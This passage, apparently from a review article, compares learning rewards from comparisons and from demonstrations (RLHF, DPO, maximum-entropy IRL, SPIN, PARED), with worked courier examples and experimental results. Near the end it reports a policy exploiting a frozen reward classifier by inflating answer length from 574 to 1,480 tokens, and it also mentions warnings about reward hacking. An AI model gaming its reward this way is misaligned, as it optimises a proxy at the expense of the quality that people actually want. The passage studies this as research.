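In this framework, demonstrations and comparisons also differ in how easily the learner can know what the options were, which the formula requires. The dispatcher's options are on her screen, but the courier may never have heard of the back lane. A learner that assumes he knows about it will conclude from his trips that he dislikes it. Zeng and colleagues name this as a limitation of learning from demonstrations, which assumes complete knowledge of the available choices. A demonstrator who writes an answer to a prompt has certainly not considered every possible answer.

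### One model for rankings and demonstrations

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) places the two methods in a single statistical model, the Plackett–Luce model, in which a person ranks options by choosing the best, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With the courier's rewards, the probability of ranking the canal first, the high street second and the back lane third is 0.665 × 0.731, or 0.486.

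With only two options, the model becomes Bradley–Terry. When the options are all possible trajectories from a given start and the learner sees only the first choice, it becomes maximum-entropy IRL, if each action has a fixed outcome. Zhu's group distinguishes the methods by how the data arises, since in IRL the learner watches what people do and nobody asks for a comparison.

They then bounded how far the estimated reward can be from the true one. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that the learner has n observations. Leaving out smaller terms, the bounds are

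- comparisons of two trajectories: error ≤ constant × √(d / n)
- maximum-entropy IRL: error ≤ constant × T × √(d / n)

where T is the largest number of trajectories possible from any starting point. Keeping the second guarantee equally strong as T grows requires the number of demonstrations to grow with the square of T. For text, T is astronomically large, so the guarantee is worthless.

These bounds are upper limits on the error, and the actual error may be far smaller, so they do not show that demonstrations are less informative than comparisons. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an analysis that splits each demonstration into many pairwise comparisons could reduce the dependence on T. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, a few minutes of recorded play did what hours of comparisons could not, which also makes it hard to read the bounds as a measure of information.

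### A policy that implies a reward

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. It makes the connection in the other direction, from a policy back to a reward. Finn and Ermon, who co-wrote the paper, had previously worked on imitation and IRL, Finn on guided cost learning and Ermon on GAIL.

The method starts from the formula for the best penalised policy and solves it for the reward:

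r(answer) = β log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)) + β log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it disappears from the difference between two rewards:

r(A) − r(B) = β log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β log(π(B) / π₀(B))

Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of a rater's choice in terms of the policy alone. Training then adjusts the policy to maximize the probability of the raters' choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

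The policy still implies a reward. In the example with three answers, training has made A 3.2 times as likely as it was, B 1.2 times and C 0.43 times. The logarithms of these ratios are 1.16, 0.16 and −0.84, which are the original rewards of 2, 1 and 0 minus 0.84. Finding the reward for which a given policy is optimal is the problem Ng and Russell posed in 2000. Here the policy is a trained model's instead of a demonstrator's, and the penalty for drifting from the original policy makes the reward unique up to a constant for each prompt.

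DPO and RLHF are not equivalent, though, because of the sum that cancelled. Zeng and colleagues reproduce an example in which the starting model writes A half the time, B half the time and C never, and the only data is that a rater prefers A to B. The formula for the best policy multiplies C's probability under the starting model, which is zero, by the exponential of its reward, so RLHF never produces C, and with this data it ends up always writing A. The DPO loss contains only A and B, so it reaches its minimum when the policy stops writing B, however often it writes C. A policy that writes A 10 per cent of the time and C 90 per cent fits the data perfectly.

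Maximum-entropy IRL would avoid this mistake because its normalising sum includes C. A demonstration of A therefore counts as evidence against every other answer, while a comparison is evidence only against the answer that lost. RLHF compensates by penalising the policy for moving away from the starting model, but DPO enforces that penalty only on the answers in its data.

The reward that a DPO policy implies can also be poor. Zeng's group used the same comparisons to train a seven-billion-parameter model with DPO and to train an ordinary reward model, then measured how often each gave the higher score to the better of two answers in a standard test set. The ordinary reward model averaged 71 per cent, while the DPO policy's implied reward averaged 51 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. The result shows that a reward calculated from a policy is not guaranteed to be useful, though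 one comparison with one small model cannot show that implied rewards are always bad.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al.) examines which rewards a learner still could not tell apart after seeing unlimited data of each kind.

| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Behaviour of a noisily rational demonstrator | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
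| Comparisons of whole trajectories by a rater who makes Bradley–Terry errors | A constant, a restricted form of potential shaping, and the rewards of steps that can never occur |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories by a rater who never errs | All of the above and the scale of the rewards, often more |

Comparisons therefore determine more about the reward than demonstrations do. Suppose one street has a traffic light that is red half the time, and the company deducts two points for a red light and nothing for a green one. The courier picks his street before he can see the light, so his choices depend only on the average deduction of one point. He would choose the same streets if the company deducted one point whatever the colour. The dispatcher can compare a trip that met a red light with one that met a green light, and her answers distinguish the two rewards. The difference matters if the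 council retimes the light so that it is rarely red, because the street then becomes more attractive only under the first reward.

The dispatcher can also judge whether a trip from one depot is worth more than a trip from another, which the courier can't show because he does not choose where he starts.

The third row of the table may be surprising. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of the gap between two rewards from how often a rater makes mistakes, so a rater who always prefers the canal to the high street shows that the canal is better but not by how much. The estimate also depends on her making mistakes in exactly the way the model assumes.

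Comparisons lose most of their advantage over demonstrations when a language model answers a single prompt. The outcome of adding a token is certain, and raters usually compare answers to the same prompt. In principle, unlimited comparisons or unlimited demonstrations would determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt, as long as the learner knew the writers' habits.

When data is limited, it matters more which options are compared. Zhu and colleagues note that when each option has its own unrelated reward, comparisons determine the rewards up to a constant only if they link all the options together. If the dispatcher compares the canal with the high street, and the back lane with the detour, her answers don't show how the first pair ranks against the second. The remaining constant has to be fixed by convention, so their theory requires the reward's weights to add up to zero.

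That constant is harmless when the options are whole trips, but it can do damage when raters compare short clips, as they did in 2017, because it then applies to every step. Suppose the dispatcher judges one-minute clips and the learner adds one point to the reward for every minute. Any two clips still differ by the same amount, so the new reward fits her answers as well as the old one did. But each minute now adds half a point instead of subtracting it. The canal path scores 6, the high street 3, the back lane 0 and the hour-long detour 30, so the robot takes the detour. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, suggest that this may partly explain why researchers commonly make every episode the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did.

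### Do raters judge rewards or decisions?

Knox's group also questions whether comparisons are evidence about a reward at all. Suppose the dispatcher watches two one-minute clips of the robot on the canal path, one where it walks towards the customer and one where it walks away. Neither clip includes a road crossing, so the robot loses half a point in each. A model that adds up the reward inside each clip predicts that she will choose at random, but she will almost certainly prefer the clip where the robot walks towards the customer.

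Knox and colleagues propose that people judge the quality of the decisions they see. The measure is the *optimal advantage* of an action, which is the total reward the agent can expect after taking that action and behaving optimally from then on, minus the total it could expect by behaving optimally from the start. The best action has an advantage of zero and every worse action a negative one. The regret of a clip is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed, and the model of the rater becomes

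P(A preferred to B) = exp(−regret(A)) / (exp(−regret(A)) + exp(−regret(B)))

Walking towards the customer has no regret. Walking away for a minute wastes that minute and another to come back, so its regret is one point, and under the formula the dispatcher prefers the first clip 73 per cent of the time. The group reports that in its earlier 2022 work, this model gave a real set of human answers a higher probability than the usual model did, and needed fewer answers to learn.

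If this is right, the scores that the usual training procedure fits to answers approximate optimal advantages, though its users treat them as rewards. Knox and colleagues prove that this mistake would do no harm if the scores were exact, because the best policy under the true advantages is also the best policy under the true reward. In their simulations, an agent even learned faster from the fitted scores than from the true reward, because each score already reflected where an action leads.

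Fitted scores are never exact, and small errors can give a loop, such as walking round the block, a positive total. The robot will then keep repeating it. If every loop has a negative total, the robot will hurry to end the episode even when it should carry on. The researchers tested this in 90 small grid worlds, with a program giving the answers. They compared a policy that takes the highest-scoring action with one that is optimal when the scores count as rewards. The two policies performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total predicted which would do better. Including steps after the end of an episode, with a reward of zero, brought the best score in each state closer to the zero it should have been, but did not remove the problem.

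The distinction between rewards and advantages matters more when the environment changes, because an advantage, unlike a reward, depends on the layout of the rest of the town. After the council closes the canal path, a robot with the company's reward can plan again and take the high street. A robot with learned advantages would still score the canal gate as the best way out of the depot. Fu and colleagues had faced the same problem in adversarial IRL, and separated the long-run value from the reward before transferring the reward to a damaged robot.

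For a single answer to a single prompt, it makes no difference whether the rater compares rewards or regrets. Both answers start from the same prompt and end the episode, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. In a conversation, the two models of the rater can disagree, because a clarifying question may be worth little by itself but greatly improve the replies that follow. Chatbot developers have usually trained each reply against its own score and ignored later turns. Knox and colleagues call this unexplained if the score is a reward. If the score is an advantage, the rater has already accounted for the later turns, so training is right to ignore them.

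If raters judge the quality of decisions instead of adding up the reward they see, a developer has to infer the true reward from those judgements. This requires working out the best decisions under each candidate reward, and doing so again whenever the candidate changes. Early IRL methods had to solve a planning problem after every adjustment for the same reason. Methods based on comparisons avoided this computation only by assuming that raters add up the reward they see.

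### Is a judgement a form of behaviour?

IRL began as an attempt to explain observed behavior. Kang gives the example of a health economist who studies physicians' treatment choices to learn how much risk they accept for a given benefit. The economist has a fixed record of decisions and cannot ask the physicians to make new ones. The goal is to estimate that trade-off, whether or not anyone ever trains a policy on it.

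*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) has a chapter on RLHF among the methods for computing good policies, and leaves "the inverse problem of inferring preferences from observed behavior" to a companion volume. Rawat's explanation of how economics and engineering differ supports this division. Economists mostly want to understand the world, so they focus on estimating the objective and get the best policy as a by-product, whereas engineers want the policy itself so they can act in the world. By that test RLHF is engineering, because its developers want a model that gives good answers. Those who use DPO never even build a reward model.

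The objection to calling preference training inverse reinforcement learning has a stronger basis than the researchers' aims. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which people show by acting, from stated preferences, which they give when asked, and comparisons are stated preferences. A physician's choice decides what happens to the patient, but a rater who picks the trajectory in which a parcel goes by canal does not send a parcel anywhere. The trajectories are also the machine's, so a reward fitted to the comparisons does not explain how any person acts in the machine's environment.

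Jeon's group would reply that answering a question is also an act, and that the learner can infer a reward from it in the same way. The mathematics is sound, but the rationality assumption is now about whether the dispatcher watches carefully and reports honestly, rather than how well the courier plans a trip, so the mistakes will differ.

With language models, there is also little reinforcement learning to invert. When a whole answer counts as one action, fitting the reward is an ordinary problem of estimating preferences from choices, with no need to work out how an early action serves a distant goal. Such estimation is much older than IRL. Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952, and McFadden used a model of the same family in 1974 to study how people choose between modes of urban transport. Saying that IRL and RLHF both estimate a model of choice is at least as accurate as saying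 that one is a form of the other. IRL adds a planning problem, which RLHF in its usual form leaves out.

### What the shared description changes

Calling RLHF a form of IRL does not change how anyone trains a reward model, since the contractors' answers, the loss and the code remain the same. The benefits that people once hoped for from IRL, such as a reward that holds up in a new environment or goals that nobody has put into words, depend on the data and on the assumptions about the person who supplied it, not on the name.

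Because the two methods share the same mathematics, results about one can apply to the other. For example, Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking of four to nine answers into pairs and fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the pairs. Zhu and colleagues showed that this gives the right reward with enough data, but that treating each ranking as a series of choices gives a more precise estimate from a large data set. In simulations with rankings of four and nine options, the second method had the smaller error, and the difference was larger with nine.

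Learning from comparisons and learning from demonstrations both have trouble with options that the data barely covers. Zhu's group constructed a problem with four options in which a policy that maximizes the best-fitting reward does badly on average, however many comparisons the learner collects. An option that appears in few comparisons may win them by luck and get too high a reward, and the policy then chooses it. The solution is to score each option by the lowest reward that is still plausible given the data, which lowers the scores of options the data covers poorly. The average loss then shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The same method has a guarantee for maximum-entropy IRL. The researchers note that InstructGPT's penalty for drifting from its starting model has a similar effect, since it keeps the policy near the kinds of answers that raters have seen.

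## What happens when rewards are learned from demonstrations in today's language models?

A reward model can learn from either demonstrations or comparisons, so a developer could train one on the written answers already used for supervised fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues ask why existing alignment methods learn rewards only from comparisons. Since 2024, several research groups have tried learning them from demonstrations. Their methods have mostly improved on supervised fine-tuning, but the evidence comes from small models, and in the most detailed study a much stronger model wrote the expert answers.

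### The case for demonstrations

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, criticize comparisons for the recurring cost of rating and question the Bradley–Terry formula. They also argue that comparisons are noisy, because raters usually compare two answers from the same model, and that they raise privacy problems, because a hospital often can't show its patients' records to outside raters. But the hospital already has its doctors' diagnoses and prescriptions, and a company with a help desk has transcripts of its best staff. These demonstrations are by-products of other work, and developers had typically used such data only for supervised fine-tuning.

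Sun and van der Schaar also claim that demonstrations always have higher quality and less noise, but this is too strong. Stiennon et al. trained summarization models on comparisons, and raters preferred those models' summaries to the Reddit summaries that had served as demonstrations.

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, add that only the reward is unknown when a language model generates text. A learner can therefore produce any number of its own answers and compare them with the expert's.

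Supervised fine-tuning penalises a model for giving low probability to anything an expert wrote, so the model spreads its probability over everything in the data. Imitation that uses the model's own answers can instead penalise it for writing what experts would seldom write, which lets it concentrate on their most typical answers. Sun and van der Schaar point out that this second objective requires the probability that an expert would write a given answer, which nobody knows. A classifier trained to separate expert answers from the model's can stand in for that probability, as in adversarial IRL.

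### A small change to supervised fine-tuning

It is also possible to do without a classifier. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote IQ-Learn, the method that derives both policy and reward from a single network, so that supervised fine-tuning becomes a special case. For each token in an expert's answer, training reduces

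loss = −log π + λ(v + log π − γv′)²

Here π is the probability that the model gives to the expert's token, v is the estimated value of the text before that token, v′ is the value after it, and λ weights the second term. The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which is all that remains when λ is zero. The expression in brackets is, up to scale, the reward that IQ-Learn assigns to the token. Squaring it discourages extreme rewards and ties each token's probability to the value of the text that follows. The values come from the model's own outputs, so the method needs no separate reward network or sampled answers.

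The Google DeepMind group tested this on T5 and PaLM 2 models with between 250 million and three billion parameters. The tasks were summarising news articles and Reddit posts, solving mathematical word problems, and translating, all scored with standard automatic measures. IRL did as well as supervised fine-tuning or better. The gains on the T5 models were small and were clearest in mathematics. IRL also produced more varied answers, which would help at the comparison stage because a rater learns little from near-identical answers.

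Wulfmeier's group also tested a version of GAIL. To keep its adversarial training stable, they started from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and kept next-token prediction in the loss.

### Teaching a classifier to recognise experts

A classifier trained to tell expert answers from a model's answers may learn to detect who wrote the text instead of how good it is. Sun and van der Schaar warn that a reward learned this way is prone to reward hacking. They instead trained the classifier on answers from the same model before and after supervised fine-tuning, which differ less in origin. They used the resulting reward to pick the best of several answers and did no adversarial training, so their favourable results on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data do not show whether a policy could exploit the reward.

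Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, did train the critic and the policy together. Their method, RARO, trains the critic to score an expert's answer and the policy's answer relative to each other. They applied it to reasoning, where developers normally use a program to check the final answer. RARO beat the other methods that lacked such a checker, both on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and on general mathematics. On Countdown it nearly matched training with a checker, and on mathematics its results followed a similar trend to the checker's as the researchers scaled up. It did much better than every baseline at writing poetry, which no program can check.

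The poetry result matters most for alignment, since a developer with a checker has little need for IRL. It is also the least well tested, because no checker can confirm that a poem is better. Cai and colleagues call their training stable, but they list efficiency, larger models, a more interpretable reward and stability across more kinds of task as future work.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes different approaches taken by two groups in 2026. Damani's group built VARL, which combines a checker with a classifier trained on demonstrations. The checker determines whether an answer is right, and the classifier scores the answers that pass, rewarding the policy for solving the problem as an expert would. When the classifier was given whole stories, it relied on their length and training became unstable. Training was steadier when it was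 given a summary of each story's features instead.

Jelassi's group dropped the classifier. Their method, EBFT, feeds the expert's and the policy's answers to a frozen language model and records the model's activations. EBFT then rewards the policy for bringing the average activations for its answers closer to the average for the expert's. Abbeel and Ng matched averages in the same way in 2004, but used features such as following distance instead of activations. EBFT also keeps next-token prediction in its training, as Wulfmeier's version of GAIL did.

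### Counting every expert answer as the winner

Developers can also use demonstrations directly in tools built for comparisons. In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), the model writes its own answer to each prompt in the demonstration data, and the system labels the expert's answer as better without anyone comparing the two. DPO then trains the model on these pairs, the improved model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. Ibarz's automatic labels relied on the same assumption that the expert does better than the system being trained, as does the method of Brown, Ek and Mullins. That method can also use failed demonstrations, which it normally ranks below whatever the agent does.

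In the delivery robot example, such labels measure how often the courier takes each route relative to the robot. Suppose the robot takes each of its three routes equally often, while the courier takes the canal path on 50 per cent of trips and the high street on 30 per cent. The company pairs each courier trip with a random robot trip and always marks the courier's as better. When a pair contains one canal trip and one high-street trip, the canal trip is the courier's, and so is marked better, 62.5 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula turns that share into a reward gap of 0.51 in the canal's favour, the same gap that the adversarial classifier found from these trips.

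Wiliński and colleagues show in general that, with enough data and a flexible enough reward model, an answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio between how often the expert writes it and how often the language model does. The score measures how typical the answer is of the expert, and it tracks quality only as far as the expert's habits do. When the language model writes an answer as good as the expert's, the label marking it as worse is wrong, and this happens more often as the model improves.

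Zeng and colleagues compared SPIN with an IRL method that uses the same kind of pairs. The IRL method fits an explicit reward model to them, then trains the policy against it by reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting. Both methods started from a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model already fine-tuned with supervised learning on UltraChat, a large set of conversations generated by a language model, and both used UltraChat again as their demonstrations. The scores come from MT-Bench, in which a language model marks answers to 80 questions and their follow-ups out of ten.

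| Model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 5.66 | 5.09 | 5.37 |
| SPIN, one round | 6.75 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| SPIN, two rounds | 3.18 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| IRL, one round | 6.71 | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| IRL, two rounds | 7.01 | 6.19 | 6.60 |

After one round, the two methods performed similarly, and both had further improved the model using demonstrations it had already learned to copy. After a second round, SPIN fell well below its starting point while the IRL method kept improving. One possible reason is DPO's weaker control over drift. The test used only 80 questions and one model, so it shows that SPIN can fail but not how often it does.

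Adding demonstrations to comparisons also improved a reward model. Zeng's group trained one reward model on comparisons alone and another on those comparisons plus demonstrations from UltraChat, each paired with an answer from the starting model. On a standard test set, the model trained on both picked the better answer 72.6 per cent of the time, against 71.2 per cent for the model trained on comparisons alone. It did much better on reasoning (76.8 against 69.2 per cent) and slightly worse on difficult chat questions.

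### PARED: a reward made of eight numbers

Wiliński and colleagues asked whether a very simple classifier could extract a useful reward from demonstrations. Their method, PARED, reduces each answer to eight numbers. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, five measure how much of the answer belongs to each of five automatically derived topics, and one is the answer's length. The classifier has 44 weights, one for each number, each square and each product of two different numbers, and anyone can read them. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that an expert wrote the answer. PARED refits the classifier to the policy's latest answers as the policy trains.

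The experiments used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. GPT-5.1 acted as the expert and answered 2,000 of them twice, once for adults and once for children, which gave 4,000 demonstrations. The policy was an instruction-tuned Qwen model with three billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the trained policy's answers with the original Qwen's on 400 new prompts for each audience. It judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers excluded pairs on which its verdict changed. They repeated the experiment with a four-billion-parameter Gemma policy.

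The table gives the percentage of decided contests that each trained model won against its own original version. "After" means that training followed supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations.

| Method | Qwen | Qwen, after | Gemma | Gemma, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0 | – | 50.1 | – |
| PARED | 72.1 | 85.8 | 51.7 | 61.8 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 82.0 | 47.1 | 54.2 |
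| Helpfulness and harmlessness scores alone | 72.4 | 73.8 | 68.4 | 75.9 |

On Qwen, with 4,000 demonstrations, supervised fine-tuning alone beat PARED alone, and PARED after fine-tuning did best. Adding the learned reward after fine-tuning raised the result from 71.9 to 80.1 per cent for adults and from 85.8 to 91.5 per cent for children. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED alone beat supervised fine-tuning, by 64.6 to 57.9 per cent, and PARED after fine-tuning reached 65.5 per cent.

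PARED's margin over DPO is less certain. Their 95 per cent intervals after fine-tuning overlap (83.0 to 88.2 for PARED and 78.9 to 84.7 for DPO), and these reflect only the limited number of test prompts, not the variation between training runs. DPO also trained for 250 steps on fixed pairs, while PARED trained for 1,250 steps on fresh answers. More importantly, DPO learned from demonstrations here too, since each of its pairs contrasted a GPT-5.1 answer with a saved Qwen answer, much as in SPIN's first round. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using demonstrations and does not test either against training on human comparisons.

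In the last row of the table, the policy simply maximised the average of its helpfulness and harmlessness scores, and the training used none of GPT-5.1's answers. This matched PARED on the original Qwen, beat it by a wide margin on Gemma both before and after fine-tuning, and did clearly worse only on the fine-tuned Qwen. It also beat every result that PARED achieved with 500 demonstrations, though it had the larger set of prompts to train on. PARED may therefore get much of its information about quality from the model that supplies two of its eight numbers.

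The changes in those numbers during training support the same conclusion. PARED is supposed to make the policy's answers resemble the expert's. The distance between the two sets of answers fell by about 69 per cent when PARED started from the original Qwen, but roughly tripled when it started from the fine-tuned Qwen, which gave the best results. There, the judge's approval rose as the answers moved away from the expert's on the features PARED was matching, so closer imitation of those features can't explain the gain.

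The ranking was different on a second dataset, which contained 4,000 answers from DeepSeek-V3.2 to more general prompts. Qwen won 56.1 per cent of contests after supervised fine-tuning, 71.7 per cent after PARED alone and 66.6 per cent after both.

### How a policy exploited length

Because the classifier's weights are readable, Wiliński and colleagues could see how a policy exploited it. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 532 tokens, and the classifier learned to score longer answers higher. When the researchers froze the classifier and trained the fine-tuned Qwen against it, Qwen's answers grew from 574 tokens to 1,480. By the end, the frozen classifier rated a Qwen answer as more expert-like than a real expert answer about 92 per cent of the time, but Qwen's win rate was only 58.1 per cent. When the system kept refitting the classifier, the answers settled at about 650 tokens and the win rate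 was 85.8 per cent.

Ibarz's frozen reward models had failed on Atari in the same way, and fresh comparisons had fixed the problem. Here fresh samples from the policy fixed it without any human labour, because they could be checked against the expert's existing answers, which showed that 1,480 tokens was too long. This is an advantage of demonstrations, but it covers only faults that make the policy's answers differ from the expert's on the eight features. A persuasive falsehood of ordinary length on an ordinary topic would go undetected unless the Gemma scorer caught it.

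Removing length from the features also worked. Without it, the fine-tuned Qwen won about 84 per cent of contests whether or not the classifier was refitted, and PARED alone reached 84.6 per cent. However, the researchers judged these runs in a separate batch. The choice of features therefore had a large effect, and that choice is hard to make without a judge to measure the results. Orsini's group had the same difficulty with simulated robots and used the true reward to tune adversarial methods.

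Wiliński and colleagues saw no instability in their runs, but their classifier is tiny and can't memorise the demonstrations as a large network can. Even so, much of what it learned was probably which model wrote the answer. In a test on new prompts, it correctly separated GPT-5.1's demonstrations from a different model's answers in 87.5 per cent of pairs. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, one with the special instructions for adults or children and one without, the figure fell to 67.6 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

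### When a stronger model writes the demonstrations

The old objection that demonstrations cost too much hardly applies to PARED, since 4,000 of them would cost about nine dollars at the early-2025 price of a GPT-4o answer. But machine comparisons are cheap too, so IRL gains no price advantage, and Zeng and colleagues still say that demonstrations typically cost more than comparisons. The exceptions are the cases Sun and van der Schaar describe, where the demonstrations already exist and can't be sent to a rater for privacy reasons.

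Using a stronger model as the demonstrator also postpones the problem of flawed demonstrations. A three-billion-parameter policy can improve for a long time before it reaches the level of GPT-5.1, and until then copying its teacher's mistakes does little harm. But Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the reward signal weakens by construction as the policy approaches the demonstrations. Once the classifier can no longer tell them apart, the reward no longer drives the policy to improve. A developer training the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to copy, and would have to return to human experts, whose answers are expensive and may be worse than the model's own. Comparisons would avoid this limit as long as raters could judge the answers.

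These experiments also weaken the idea that language models are especially suited to learning from comparisons. PARED differs from RLHF only in where the reward comes from. Both sample answers from the policy, score each finished answer and penalise drift from the starting model.

There is little evidence that developers use rewards learned from demonstrations outside research. Wulfmeier's group worked at Google DeepMind and used the company's PaLM 2 models, which shows interest inside a major laboratory, but their paper reports experiments on small models and does not describe how Google trains its products. In 2026, Zeng and colleagues still described supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF as the standard process.
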